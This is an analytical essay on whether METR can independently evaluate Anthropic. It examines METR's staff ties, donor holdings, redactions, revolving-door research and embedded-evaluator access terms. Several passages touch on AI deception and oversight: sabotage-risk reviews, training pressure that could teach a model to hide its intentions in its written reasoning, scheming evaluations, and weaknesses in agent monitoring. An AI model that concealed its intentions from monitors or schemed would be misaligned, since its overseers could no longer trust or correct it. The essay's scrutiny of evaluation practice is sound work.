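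The team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. Greenblatt, one of the newest people on METR's staff page, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the text of a podcast episode, that Greenblatt later said he had been seriously wrong.

At least one person at METR had higher expectations. In July, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He based this on standard economic assumptions and Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He noted that others at METR disagreed. His estimate was for individual researchers, and a researcher who can write experiments twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to run them. So he could have been right about output even if Anthropic's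 overall progress had barely sped up.

If METR's result is right, Greenblatt underestimated the acceleration despite having worked on AI safety for years, which doesn't fit well with the idea that early adopters always exaggerate. But a finding can surprise a team and still support its existing views. METR exists because its founders thought AI might become dangerous, and a doubling in speed supports that view much more than the 2025 slowdown did. The slowdown is better evidence that METR reports what it finds, because it went against both what people expected and what METR's mission would lead it to look for.

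The Anthropic report shows some signs of restraint. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the whole company's. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani for the Associated Press, also reported disagreement within METR's team.

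However, outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of its analysis of what might slow progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quoted METR's admission that the public "has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

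The redactions make the backgrounds of METR's staff matter more. Anyone could reanalyse the 2025 trial from its published data, and an economist did. For the Anthropic report, readers have to trust a small group to weigh ambiguous evidence that only they and the company have seen. Such a group could share a blind spot that no one outside could find. The difficulty varies across METR's work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved four companies, METR said that apart from exceptions it had marked, the redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions.

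Some people have tried to check the public part of the evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If one allows for that jump, the test scores suggest progress about 1.4 times as fast as before. This is a good objection to the headline figure, though 1.4 is still within METR's range. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that the test scores weren't METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. The economist Karthik Tadepalli compared the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced by it.

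These checks were less independent than they look. Ord has written about existential risk for many years, and Shlegeris leads an organisation that works closely with METR, and some people have worked at both. The debate shows that people in the AI safety community are willing to criticise one another's numbers, but it is weaker evidence of what a sceptical statistician would have concluded from the redacted pages.

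Anthropic has since given some support to METR's conclusion. Its threshold was AI speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures, so Anthropic's statement was true but gave readers very little idea of how close it was to the threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company said in its latest filing for its stock market launch that it had now crossed the threshold, partly on the basis of models it expected to have soon. But a company about to sell shares may not mind investors hearing that its research is getting faster, which makes Anthropic a poor independent source on this.

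### METR's verdicts on Anthropic

If METR's ties to Anthropic made it lenient, that should show in its reviews of the company's safety claims, which vary a good deal. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. It found the evidence clearly presented and reasonably complete, and thought the redactions were justified on balance. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public version.

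In November METR openly criticised Anthropic's public August report, saying it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This was unwelcome criticism of a company that had just given METR unusually good access and could decide whether to do so again.

This criticism makes it unlikely that METR simply approves whatever Anthropic writes, but it doesn't rule out a milder bias. A reviewer with no friends at the company might have worded the November criticism more harshly. To test this, someone would have to compare reviews of the same document by people with and without ties to Anthropic, but METR publishes one joint view.

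### The people behind the time horizons

The strongest documented case against METR concerns the people it recruited as a baseline for comparison with AI models. In January 2026, Nathan Witkin criticised in detail the human completion times that METR uses to calculate its time horizons.

In the original measurement, 97 of the 170 tasks came from a set called HCAST. Its creators had recruited engineers mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees. The 140 engineers made 563 attempts, and METR used 286 successful ones, about three per task. Witkin argued that nobody could generalise to software engineers from three people per task drawn from one social network.

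He also objected to METR paying the engineers by the hour, at $50 to $100, because they earned more if they worked slowly. That would make the tasks seem longer than they were and the AI systems that completed them seem more capable. But the engineers could also earn bonuses for finishing quickly and successfully.

Recruiting from METR's network could also have shifted the times in either direction. METR's acquaintances may be unusually good programmers. If so, a typical engineer would need longer, and METR is understating AI's time horizon. Counting only successful attempts probably has a similar effect on hard tasks, because the people who would have needed longest often gave up. But the engineers were new to each task, and someone who had worked on the same software for years might finish much faster. So the sample is a weakness, but it doesn't clearly lead METR to exaggerate the danger.

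How much this matters depends on whether one wants to know the time horizon itself or how fast it is growing. If every human time is too long by the same factor, the horizon METR measures is too long by that factor, but it still doubles exactly when the true one does. For example, if the human times are all twice as long as they should be, a measured rise from two hours to four would really be a rise from one hour to two over the same number of months.

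An error that grows with the length of the task would also distort the trend. Suppose the measured time is proportional to the true time raised to the power 1.2, so that the times for longer tasks are overstated by more. Each doubling of the true time then multiplies the measured time by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. If the measured horizon doubled every four months, the true one would double every 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 months, which is slower than METR reported but still fast. Only a much larger distortion would make the growth unremarkable, so Witkin goes too far when he concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark.

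His other objections have little to do with whom METR knows. About a third of the HCAST tasks had public solutions, which models may have seen in training. METR had also rated how closely its longer tasks resembled messy real-world work, and none of the models it first tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. METR published both facts itself, and models have improved greatly since then. Part of Witkin's complaint was that the result on the messier half should have been the main one, although it would have attracted much less attention.

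In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care that went into the tasks in METR's original 2025 publication and found the technical report mostly responsible. But he said METR's blog and social media posts dropped the report's qualifications and claimed far more than the study supported. If he's right, the bias was in how METR described its results rather than in the measurements. A shared belief could also do the most harm at that stage, because a team convinced that AI is advancing dangerously fast may not notice that its summary sounds more certain than its data justify.

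METR revised the measurement in January 2026, adding tasks that take people longer and removing some flawed ones, according to *METR Time Horizons*. This addresses some complaints about the tasks but doesn't improve the human sample. To do that, METR could advertise to engineers who have no connection with its staff, give them tasks that its acquaintances have already done, and compare the times. Testing even 50 of these engineers would show whether the two groups differed a lot, and METR could use the result to correct the older figures.

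### Overseers who leave for the industry

Overseers in other professions make thousands of recorded decisions, and many later change jobs, which provides data that AI evaluation lacks. Three studies examined whether people treat an industry differently when they are about to join it, and they reached different conclusions.

In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied credit analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and focused on those who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. A high rating might be deserved, so the researchers compared each departing analyst's ratings with those that other agencies gave the same company. Suppose two agencies give a company the same rating for years, then one starts rating it higher than the other does shortly before its analyst takes a job at the company.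 Better finances alone wouldn't explain the difference, since both agencies can see the company's finances.

The researchers found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before moving, but found no sign that the same analysts inflated other companies' ratings. The inflated ratings also became less informative about how risky the hiring companies were, as one would expect if the analysts were doing a favour rather than spotting something their competitors had missed.

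Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal (2015) got nearly the opposite result for lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces American securities law. They followed 336 lawyers in 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how tough the lawyers had been by the share of investors' losses recovered as damages, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the case named the chief executive.

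On average, enforcement was tougher when the lawyer later joined a firm that defended clients against the Commission. The researchers attributed this to such firms wanting skilled lawyers, who can show their skill by winning difficult cases. However, they found some evidence of softer enforcement by lawyers based in Washington, DC.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied patent examiners, many of whom later work for law firms that apply for patents on behalf of clients. They found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms where the examiner might have wanted a job. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less, which suggests that the extra ones were of lower quality.

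The first reason for the disagreement is that new employers want different things. A company with a credit rating benefits when the rating is too high, and a patent firm benefits when its clients get patents. A law firm that defends executives wants someone who will fight hard for its clients, and a lawyer who went easy on executives in her previous job would find it harder to show that she can.

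The studies also made different comparisons. Those on analysts and patent examiners compared how the same people treated future employers and everyone else. DeHaan and his co-authors mainly compared lawyers who went on to defence firms with those who didn't. Better lawyers may both win more and get better job offers, so part of the difference could come from talent rather than extra effort to impress. Someone can also work harder than her colleagues overall and still favour one company. The three results are therefore more compatible than they first appear.

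An AI evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic is in some ways like the credit analyst, because her likely employer is the company she evaluates, which benefits directly from a good evaluation. But she also resembles the securities lawyer, because AI companies hire for technical skill too.

The effect may also be smaller at an evaluator such as METR, because its staff write reports together and many people in the industry read them. A patent examiner decides many cases with little scrutiny. But any bias would be much harder to detect in an evaluator's reports. Ratings and patent grants are fairly simple decisions, and researchers can count thousands of them, whereas bias in a 100-page assessment might only make a sentence slightly gentler.

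The biggest limitation is that all three studies are about people leaving for the industry, so they provide little evidence about people who join from it. They might help in thinking about Saunders and Ziegler, who moved from METR to Anthropic, though two people are far too few for this kind of analysis. We can't infer from them whether Benton, who came from Anthropic, is likely to be lenient towards his former colleagues or unusually hard to fool. They are even less informative about the largest known group on METR's technical staff, community members who have never worked for an AI company.

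## How recruitment affects public trust

Hiring from AI companies could make people less willing to believe an evaluator, even if it never biased a finding. Most people can't check a technical assessment themselves, so they have to decide whether to trust whoever wrote it, and the writers' past employers are one of the few things they can look up.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published an experiment on how much an argument's source matters. Yale students read articles on current questions, such as whether a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible. The researchers attributed the same articles to a respected source for some students and to a dubious one for others. For the submarine article, the sources were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's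 newspaper.

Students learned about as many facts from dubious sources as from respected ones. But when the source was respected, the share of students who moved towards the article's position exceeded the share who moved away from it by 23 percentage points, compared with under 7 points when the source was dubious. Four weeks later the gap had closed, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

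Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley then divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness in *Communication and Persuasion* (1953). A source has expertise if it knows the truth, and is trustworthy if it is willing to tell it. *Pravda* could presumably have found physicists who understood reactors, but American students didn't expect it to report honestly what the physicists said.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company's outside evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests go wrong, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. Five years as an Anthropic engineer would give an evaluator more of this expertise, but it would also make people outside the company wonder whether she was independent.

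People can distrust a source without thinking she is lying. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) distinguished reporting bias, where a speaker holds back what she knows, from knowledge bias, where her background has given her a one-sided view that she sincerely believes. If an evaluator owns OpenAI shares, readers may suspect reporting bias. If she joined an AI safety group at 18, they are more likely to suspect knowledge bias, and proof of her honesty won't reassure them.

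Suspicion of an evaluator can make their approval less convincing, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a reader thinks a safeguard is equally likely to work or to be flawed, and that a skilled evaluator reaches the right verdict 90% of the time. If the reader trusts the evaluator, an approval raises the reader's confidence that the safeguard works from 50% to 90%. If the reader thinks there is a 40% chance that the evaluator, who used to work for the company, would approve the safeguard whatever the tests found, the same approval raises that confidence to only about 67%.

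1. If the safeguard works, the chance of a favourable report is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94.
2. If it is flawed, the chance of a favourable report is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.
3. After a favourable report, the reader should therefore put the chance that the safeguard works at 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.46), or about 67%. Without the suspicion it would be 90%.

The table compares this evaluator with three others. The less skilled evaluator is right 70% of the time. The reader believes there is a 40% chance that the supposed alarmist would report a flaw whatever the tests found.

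| How the reader sees the evaluator | Belief that the safeguard works after a favourable report | Belief that it is flawed after a critical report |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled and trusted | 90% | 90% |
| Skilled, suspected of going easy | 67% | 90% |
| Skilled, suspected of alarmism | 90% | 67% |
| Less skilled but trusted | 70% | 70% |

A reader who suspects that a former AI company employee might approve everything finds her reassurances slightly less convincing than those of a less skilled outsider. The suspicion does not make her less convincing when she reports a flaw, because someone who approved everything would never have reported it. Some critics suspect METR of going easy on AI companies and others suspect it of alarmism, so reassuring and critical findings will each leave some readers unconvinced.

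### Objections before 2026

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson objected to treating AI safety as a purely technical problem. Whether an AI system does harm depends partly on the people and institutions that use it, so making a model behave as its developers intend isn't enough to make it safe. They argued that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count.

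An evaluator with no conflicts of interest could still be criticised for testing only some risks. Someone mainly worried about automated welfare decisions will learn little about them from a test of whether agents can copy themselves. METR can fairly reply that it never claimed to cover every risk. The criticism is stronger when a company or government presents a report on loss of control as an assessment of overall safety.

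In March 2024, VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that the US Commerce Department planned to appoint Paul Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute, and that some staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

Christiano's expertise was hard to dispute. At OpenAI he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, which companies later used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. But he had also said in 2023 that there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people died. Colleagues who shared that worry might have thought it showed he would take the job seriously, while those who found it baseless might have thought he had reached his conclusion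 before the institute ran any tests.

The reported objections to Christiano were mainly about his beliefs and the people who shared them. His ties to companies seem to have caused less concern, even though the institute might test Anthropic's models. He had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, and stepped down to join the institute. A rule against hiring from AI companies would not have answered the main objections.

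The episode is weak evidence of how NIST's staff felt in general. The sources were anonymous, and no resignations over the appointment seem to have become public. The department went ahead with the appointment in April.

### The dispute of September 2026

METR faced a much more public argument after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that every frontier AI company take in embedded evaluators, and named METR as an example. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought these evaluators could check in detail whether a company followed the safety practices it claimed to.

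Critics attacked METR within days. In a post that drew nearly 5 million views, the Substack author Bass (2026) called for a Congressional investigation into what he described as a self-reinforcing network around Anthropic. The New York Post followed the next day. By 17 September, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) had extended the charge to other organisations that warn about AI.

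Parts of the argument predated Amodei's essay. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had claimed that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had documented hundreds of groups calling for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traced much of their funding to a few donors in effective altruism, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Amodei's essay gave critics a reason to apply the same argument to METR.

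METR does not appear to have answered the September critics point by point. Its side of the argument comes mostly from its policies, earlier statements and publications about its work.

### Past employment

Bass claimed that people in the network "just shuffle between organizations". Some do, such as Ziegler, Saunders and Benton, but few of the METR technical staff whose backgrounds are known came directly from an AI company.

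Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so people who worked at OpenAI before 2021 may know them well. Christiano and Amodei, for example, were colleagues there. A former OpenAI employee could therefore have friends at Anthropic without ever having worked for it. METR's founder came from OpenAI, and that background may not make favouritism towards Anthropic less likely, even though OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival.

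Barnes's account of METR's hiring is the closest to a reply, but it doesn't establish whether any former Anthropic employees now help assess the company.

### A shared community

This charge has the best evidence, much of it from METR itself. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem.

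METR had admitted to the ties before Gyges used them against it. But the passage doesn't give the number of staff involved or name the companies, and a reader can't tell whether any of those staff review a close friend's work.

Barrabi's (2026) New York Post article, *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*, focuses on METR's roots in effective altruism. The link is real, as the number of former grantmakers and student organisers at METR shows. But the article attributes political views to the group, including support for open borders, and says effective altruists believe that technology can solve all the world's problems. It also presents METR as the evaluator Amodei wanted for the whole industry, although he had named it only as an example.

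In *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*, a blogger responded to an earlier New York Post article on effective altruism, complaining that the newspaper attributed beliefs to a movement whose members disagree. The blogger cited two of the movement's founders, Will MacAskill and Toby Ord, who put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 2% and 10% respectively. The blogger is defending effective altruism, but the estimates show that not everyone in the movement expects disaster.

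Even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% has plenty of reason to spend her career trying to prevent it. One person's estimate of the danger can be five times another's, and both can still be much more worried than most people. Barrabi's caricature therefore doesn't resolve the early-adopter problem, and METR's openness about friendships doesn't address it.

### Household and family ties

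Gyges compared METR's staff with accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle charges by American regulators that two of its partners had become too close to clients. One of them had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer.

Gyges concluded that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet the standard for accountants. METR's disclosure doesn't provide enough evidence for that conclusion, because it mentions social ties without specifying them. Accounting rules also mainly cover people who work on an audit or can influence it, so one employee's relationship wouldn't necessarily disqualify a whole firm. This limit is less helpful to an organisation of about 35 people, where the same few leaders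 may supervise almost everything.

Critics also pointed to a family tie among METR's possible funders. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a commenter raising this with Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient. The marriage matters to the charge only if METR depends on money that Karnofsky or his former colleagues influence, because it does not connect anyone on METR's staff to Anthropic.

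### Donors with Anthropic shares

Bass's main accusation was that METR depends on donors whose wealth depends on Anthropic, so it can't damage the company without risking its own funding. Protos reported his claims without verifying them. The claims depend on one another, and some have much better support than others.

| Claim | Support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares | Forbes reported that he and his wife had moved a stake into a nonprofit, and he said their foundation held the shares | The legal entity that holds them |
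| The shares are worth over $7.7 billion | Forbes estimated the holding at up to 0.8% of a company valued at $965 billion | The actual size of the holding |
| They make up most of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation | Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion in assets | Any mention of Anthropic in its latest available tax filing |
| The same money overwhelmingly funds METR | Coefficient, which works with Good Ventures, gave $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center, a journalism nonprofit that Bass also accuses | A figure for METR |

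Bass's $7.7 billion matches 0.8% of $965 billion, so he seems to have treated the most the foundation might hold as what it does hold. His claim that METR is on Anthropic's "payroll" conflicts with METR's policy of refusing money from AI companies. Protos reports that METR also says it has never been paid for an assessment that identifies a company.

If Bass is right about the portfolio, $7.7 billion of the foundation's $10.1 billion is in Anthropic. If those shares became worthless, the foundation would still have $2.4 billion, more than 30 times the $71 million in commitments that METR had raised over six months. The foundation would have to cut its giving, and METR might lose funding, but METR's survival need not depend on Anthropic's share price.

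A weaker version of the charge remains plausible. Moskovitz replied that he gets no personal benefit from the shares, which answers an accusation of greed. But a foundation with more valuable shares can give away more, so organisations it supports could still gain from Anthropic's success. How much this matters for METR depends on how much of its income comes from donors with large Anthropic holdings, which neither Bass's post nor the Protos article establishes.

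Bass's theory is also hard to test against METR's findings. He can say METR is protecting its donors' investment if it reassures the public about Anthropic, or creating hype if it warns that Anthropic's models are powerful. METR's November criticism that Anthropic had understated its acceleration fits the hype explanation reasonably well. METR says a test of OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents found several new weaknesses, but this doesn't settle the question either, because bad news for OpenAI could be good for Anthropic.

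A better test is whether METR reports weaknesses in Anthropic's safety work, since these don't make Anthropic's models sound impressive. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) did so. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low, but said Anthropic might be overconfident about noticing hidden misbehaviour. METR also asked how much training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, since such pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible, but after checking again it found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

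Even this review won't convince everyone. One draft listed 23 issues, while the published version listed 12. METR explains that Anthropic had dealt with many of its objections and that some of the final 12 were new. Anthropic also checked the review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. METR says this check changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. Readers who trust METR will conclude that Anthropic corrected its mistakes, but others may suspect that criticism was removed in private.

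### Lack of authority

Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. These objections would apply even if METR hired nobody from AI companies. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks. But METR works inside Anthropic with the company's permission, while bank supervisors get their powers from the law and can't be removed by a bank for writing an unwelcome report.

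According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, experts worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. If a company invites only people it expects to be reasonable, the public could hear mostly from lenient evaluators, even if every report is honest.

Security professionals disagreed about how useful the arrangement was. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that six people could not audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the access the best news he had seen all week, because companies rarely volunteer for such scrutiny.

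METR partly conceded the point about authority in its 2024 statement on auditing. In October 2026 it proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions, Reuters reported. Anthropic then announced that it could not veto METR's findings, though it could require some redactions. These terms would improve on those of the 2025 review, for which METR had managed to interview only one Anthropic employee before publishing, but they still depend on Anthropic's consent.

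The political commentator Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei's concern was sincere, Karpf didn't want him to have so much power over the outcome. No change in METR's recruitment would address that objection. Legal authority wouldn't remove the problem of social ties either, since the bank regulator who told an executive "I'm one of you" worked for an agency with legal powers.

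### When insiders warn

Industry experience can also make someone more believable. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal who argued for stronger courts, against his own interest, was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor. He had little effect on people's opinions when he argued for weaker courts.

This helps to explain the attention given to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credited Coxon's post and resignation with taking safety concerns into the mainstream. NDTV reported that Coxon left before he had earned the right to keep his equity. His warning therefore cost him money, which tends to make people believe a speaker.

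But when people speak against their own interest, this is evidence only that they are reporting their beliefs honestly. Coxon may be sincere and still have absorbed an exaggerated view of the danger from the people around him. Bass made roughly this argument, presenting Coxon as a product of the network he was attacking.

Statements that go against a company's interest are also harder to identify in AI than in other industries. A tobacco executive who says cigarettes cause cancer plainly damages sales, but an AI executive's warning may attract investors. Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Former employees are therefore probably most convincing when they report a specific failure that makes the company look careless, such as a monitoring system that nobody was watching.

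Events can also persuade people who distrust both safety researchers and the people building AI. In a September 2026 episode of ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, the writer Jasmine Sun said that many on the left had seen the two groups as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe. Journalists had told her that the researchers' warnings seemed speculative. She thought the attack on Hugging Face changed their minds because it happened to a real company. Nathan Lambert, another guest, was less sure that the wider public cared.

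### Whom the public trusts

Surveys suggest that people want someone other than AI companies to assess AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, 72% of American adults said independent experts should test AI systems for safety. Smaller shares chose the government or the companies.

A Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, also published in 2025, may help explain the demand for independent experts. In the survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. More than half of the roughly 1,000 AI experts Pew also surveyed gave the same answers, so distrust of the companies is not limited to people who know little about the technology.

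A 2023 study by the University of Queensland and KPMG of about 17,000 people in 17 countries found more confidence in universities than in governments or companies to handle AI. Between 76% and 82% had confidence in their country's universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop, use and govern AI in the public interest. About a third had little or no confidence in governments and commercial organisations.

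These results don't show how much people trust METR. Respondents who prefer "independent experts" may be imagining university professors rather than former OpenAI staff or people who have worried about AI since they were students. Sun doubted that the public would have any opinion on embedded evaluators. All three surveys also came before the Hugging Face attack and the September dispute. For now, METR's reputation probably depends less on the public than on journalists, officials and other researchers, who are more likely to read about its staff and donors.

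There appears to be no experiment on whether people find an AI safety report less believable when former company employees are involved in it. In the nearest comparison, from medicine, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked American doctors to read summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funder. The odds that doctors would prescribe a drug were about half as high when the stated funder was a drug company as when it was the government's National Institutes of Health.

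The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they marked down industry-funded trials by about as much whether they were rigorous or weak. If readers of AI assessments behave similarly, better testing alone won't persuade people who distrust the testers. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns doctors' reactions to funding, and the public may react differently to past employment.

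## Rules meant to protect independence

METR charges companies nothing for its risk assessments, while Apollo Research charges the market rate. Both policies are meant to stop a company from buying a favourable verdict, but neither affects whom the evaluators hire. An evaluator could take no money from Anthropic and still be staffed by people who have friends there, or who all began to worry about AI in the same student group.

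### Working for free or charging a fee

METR accepts no compensation for reviewing companies' own risk reports or testing new models. It receives donations and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. Its policy is to disclose conflicts of interest that it can't remove.

Disclosure leaves a conflict of interest in place and relies on readers to correct for it, which they may do badly. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was high. These advisers exaggerated the value, and did so more when the volunteers knew how they were paid. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough. The comparison with METR is loose because its staff, unlike those advisers, have professional reputations to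 protect. Still, the result is a reason to take a conflicted person off an assessment instead of only disclosing the conflict.

METR's ban on donations from employees of frontier AI companies also has a gap, because it doesn't cover investors. METR says it has received funding recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund's main donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. METR could extend the ban to major shareholders, but it would lose some income.

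The free tokens are also a benefit from the companies, since METR would otherwise have to buy them or run fewer tests. A company could stop providing them after an unwelcome report. Publishing their value each year would at least show readers how much money METR would need to replace them.

According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks to be paid fair market value because it thinks evaluation should develop into an established industry. It refuses work where the pay depends on the outcome, and it refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

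These rules stop a client from paying for a particular answer, but the client can still decide not to hire Apollo again. METR has no fees to lose, though a company can withdraw METR's access. The two also face different pressures from their funders. Apollo's clients would usually prefer a reassuring report, while many of METR's donors give because they are worried about AI. One practical advantage of charging is that an evaluator's income can grow with demand for its work.

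The international ethics code for accountants limits how much an audit firm can depend on one client. If a listed company provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, the firm needs extra safeguards, and after five years it normally has to give up the audit. An evaluator whose only income was fees from frontier AI companies would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, even if they all paid the same. Only six companies signed the White House accord on independent evaluation in September, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker. A paid evaluator therefore could not meet the accountants' limit without other income, such as from the monitoring product that Apollo now sells.

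We can't settle which arrangement works better by comparing the evaluators' verdicts. In May METR, which was unpaid, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Apollo found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison, according to its *Scheming research*. METR was harsher, but the two were judging different things, and both may have been right.

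Apollo's recusal rule is clearer than a general promise to reduce conflicts, but it is narrow. Its wording would still allow someone who owns Anthropic shares to assess OpenAI, a rival. The *Conflicts of interest policy* of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) covers this case, because shares in a company's main competitors, customers or suppliers can be a relevant financial interest. The CMA also normally treats a close family member's interest as the official's own. An evaluator could adopt both rules with little difficulty, unless so many of its staff had such ties that nobody was left to do the work.

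### Anthropic's terms for METR

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

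Anthropic gave up any veto and can require redactions only within narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. These terms followed hard bargaining. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Accounts of the exceptions differ. Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the model's network) as things METR can't see, while UA.News lists the same three as things Anthropic can remove from a report. METR can still take material into account if it can read but not publish it, but if it can't read the material, both METR and the public will miss any problem there.

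Anthropic is creating three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one on the highest. Evaluators on the top two levels can publish without Anthropic's permission, but those on the middle level get less information than METR. Those on the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval before publishing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is on this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic's outside evaluators can therefore have very different degrees of independence.

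Even a short list of permitted objections can leave a company room to dispute findings. When Anthropic let METR and two university groups study about 250,000 conversations with Claude, the contracts limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, information that could help people misuse the model, confidential information and research accuracy. Research accuracy is the loosest of these grounds, because nearly any dispute about a finding can become a dispute about its accuracy.

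METR makes up for some of the secrecy by showing readers how much they are taking on trust. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers tried to mark each place where a conclusion was informed by evidence the public can't see or check. That evidence included five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

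### OpenAI's four agreements

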